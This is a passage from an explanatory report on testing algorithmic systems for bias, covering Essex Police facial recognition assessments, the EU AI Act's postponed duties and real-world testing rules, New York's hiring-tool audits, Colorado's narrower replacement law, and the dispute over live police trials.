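In May 2025 critics attacked an early equality assessment by Essex Police for relying entirely on tests of other companies' algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which had obtained the document, alleged that the force had probably breached its equality duty. The assessment is hard to defend on the reasoning in *Bridges*, because the judges in that case asked about the program the police were actually using.

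The force makes a better argument in its current assessment, dated February 2026. Jennings writes that the force asked its supplier for independent bias tests before buying, and received results from two American bodies. He argues that without a national standard, forces could only make reasonable efforts to obtain such results. These results did concern the right company's software. But Computer Weekly reports that one of the two bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, held no information to support the accuracy figures the company cited, or the company's claim that its algorithm was essentially the least biased. The current assessment repeats a version of that claim. Since the institute publishes its test data, checking with it would have been an easy and reasonable step.

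The force later commissioned two tests of the product itself, which is much closer to what *Bridges* requires, but volunteers did not walk past the cameras until six months after regular deployments began. After an audit in November 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office told the force to reduce the risks of bias and inaccuracy before resuming deployments. The Commissioner has also called for routine bias testing, which fits a duty that continues during use. Essex shows why testing needs to continue, because the supplier has changed the algorithm since the test with volunteers.

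### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", who develop a system, and fewer on "deployers", who use it. Its high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, welfare and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed several dates.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias (Article 10) | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
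| Sensitive data may be used to detect bias (Article 4a, formerly Article 10(5)) | Applies now |
| Each country must have a regulatory sandbox (Article 57) | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Real-world tests need safeguards and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | Applies now |

The law thus allows organisations to look for bias well before it requires them to. Sensitive data, which the law calls "special categories", includes ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex, age or nationality. The old rule allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use this data to detect bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so an employer can now use the data to check a tool it bought. The article states that those it newly covers have no obligation to check.

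An organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. Nobody outside the organisation may have access, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect people from misuse of their data but make outside audits and repeat tests harder. Amsterdam's arrangement, in which officials ran reporters' code and returned only totals, is one way for outsiders to check results without seeing anyone's record.

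### Sandboxes and real-world tests

A regulatory sandbox lets a developer test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Developers who follow the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith avoid fines under the AI Act, though they remain liable for damage. Sandbox tests may take place in real conditions, but WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) notes that personal data processed in a sandbox may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. A welfare office can therefore test a system on old applications in a sandbox, but cannot let the scores affect those applicants.

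Outside a sandbox, the EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing a high-risk system on real people before its launch:

- The national authority must approve the plan, though silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law requires an actual decision.
- The test may last six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output.
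- The provider must report serious incidents, and is liable for any damage the test causes.
- People must give informed consent, and may withdraw at any time and have their data deleted.

Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, organisers of a real-world test must explain its purpose, its duration, any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for the AI system's decision to be reversed before people agree to take part. Refusing to take part must not put anyone at a disadvantage.

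Testing only people who consent can distort the result. Suppose a welfare model would wrongly flag 200 of 1,000 blameless applicants in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. Only 40% of the 200 agree to be tested, perhaps because they have complicated finances and distrust the office, while 80% of all the other applicants agree, whether or not they would be flagged. The test then measures a false positive rate of 80 out of 720, or 11%, in group A and 10% in group B, so a real gap of 10 percentage points appears as about one. Organisers should therefore compare those who refuse with those who agree, as far as they lawfully can.

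The time limit is also a problem when outcomes are rare. At the Philadelphia children's hospital, even a year would have been far too short to detect a 10-point gap.

The postponement has also created an incentive to put systems into ordinary use rather than test them first, although testing is the more cautious route. Until December 2027, a city can put a new welfare model into ordinary use without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, and the Act does not require consent for ordinary use. If the city calls the same project a test, it must meet the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. Data protection law applies in both cases.

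Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards. On a plain reading, these conditions allow a shadow run but not a trial that ends in arrests. The deletion requirement might also stop a laboratory from keeping footage of a crowd to test a rival product later, as the National Physical Laboratory did with Corsight.

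### New York's audits and Colorado's retreat

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces a hiring decision must have had the tool independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but the law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

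Auditors must normally use records of real applicants. They may use test data instead if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, but the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Test data could come from invented CVs or paid volunteers, whose careers may differ from those of the people who apply. For example, if none of the test CVs have gaps in employment, the audit will miss any harm from a tool that penalises such gaps.

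Even when an audit uses real records, most of them may come from other employers. Employers can share an audit of pooled data if each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. For example, ten employers might each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. If nine select 40% of both sexes and the tenth selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women, the pooled rates are 40% for men and 38% for women, a ratio of 95%. The tenth employer's own ratio is 50%.

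Where a tool produces scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. For the two groups in the earlier bell-curve example, this gives a ratio of about 85%, but an employer that interviewed only the top 12% would have a ratio of 72%. An employer can find such gaps by asking the auditor for results on its own applicants at its own cut-off, which the law does not require. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

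Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it removes the annual assessments. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

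The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that people who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data and request a human review. These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are a poor substitute for testing because a rejected applicant with an accurate file cannot see whether the tool rejects her group more often than others.

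### The dispute over live police trials

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Li studied police face recognition trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West' with inadequate safeguards* summarises their argument. Calling London's ten deployments "trials" was misleading, because the police used them to look for wanted people, and those they arrested faced real legal consequences. The police concentrated on finding suspects and did not try to assess adverse effects. Officers tended to presume they should intervene after an alert, although an alert alone does not amount to the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone.

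Police argue that artificial tests with volunteers can show how often cameras recognise a face, but not whether officers find the right person in a crowd or treat that person properly. They add that ignoring a genuine alert for the sake of an experiment could let a dangerous suspect walk away. Jennings reports 120 arrests from 76 deployments in Essex, with four false alerts among almost 2.6 million faces scanned, and notes that police also use the cameras to look for people at risk. In *Bridges*, the judges held that using the cameras was proportionate because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

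Yeung also regards testing in real settings as important, so the disagreement is mainly about safeguards and measurement. The police have a good argument for acting on some alerts, but it does not excuse a failure to measure harm. Running a trial was no defence in *Bridges*, which the police lost partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The arrest figures also lack a comparison with similar days of policing without cameras, so nobody can tell how many of the 120 people officers would have caught anyway. The effect on Bridges, whose image the software deleted almost at once, was much smaller than the effect on someone officers stop by mistake.

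A test that films a crowd in a public square cannot rely on everyone's consent. A sign tells people about the cameras, but someone who has to cross the square to get to work cannot realistically refuse. Even a test with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, films many bystanders. The fairest way to test accuracy alone is to recruit volunteers, take no action on alerts about anyone else and delete the bystanders' data promptly.

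Volunteers can also state their ethnicity, which lets testers compare groups. South Wales Police could not work out the ethnic mix of the crowd they scanned, because they deleted nearly all the facial data. The appeal judges accepted that this was a privacy safeguard, but held that the software still needed testing for bias. Employers also lack ethnicity data when applicants leave the question blank, and New York's guidance does not let auditors guess the answer. A voluntary form that recruiters never see can provide the data without influencing the hiring decision.

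The decision to publish test results rests mostly with organisations that have a reason to delay. Under Article 60, providers send the final outcomes to the authority, not the public. Details of police tests go into a closed section of the EU database, and details of other real-world tests are public only if the provider agrees. A report on a sandbox project becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. In Britain, more than a year passed between the Cambridge test in Essex and the publication of its results, and the force kept deploying the cameras for about six months of that time. A contract would prevent that kind of delay if it fixed the publication date before testing began and let the testers publish without the buyer's approval.
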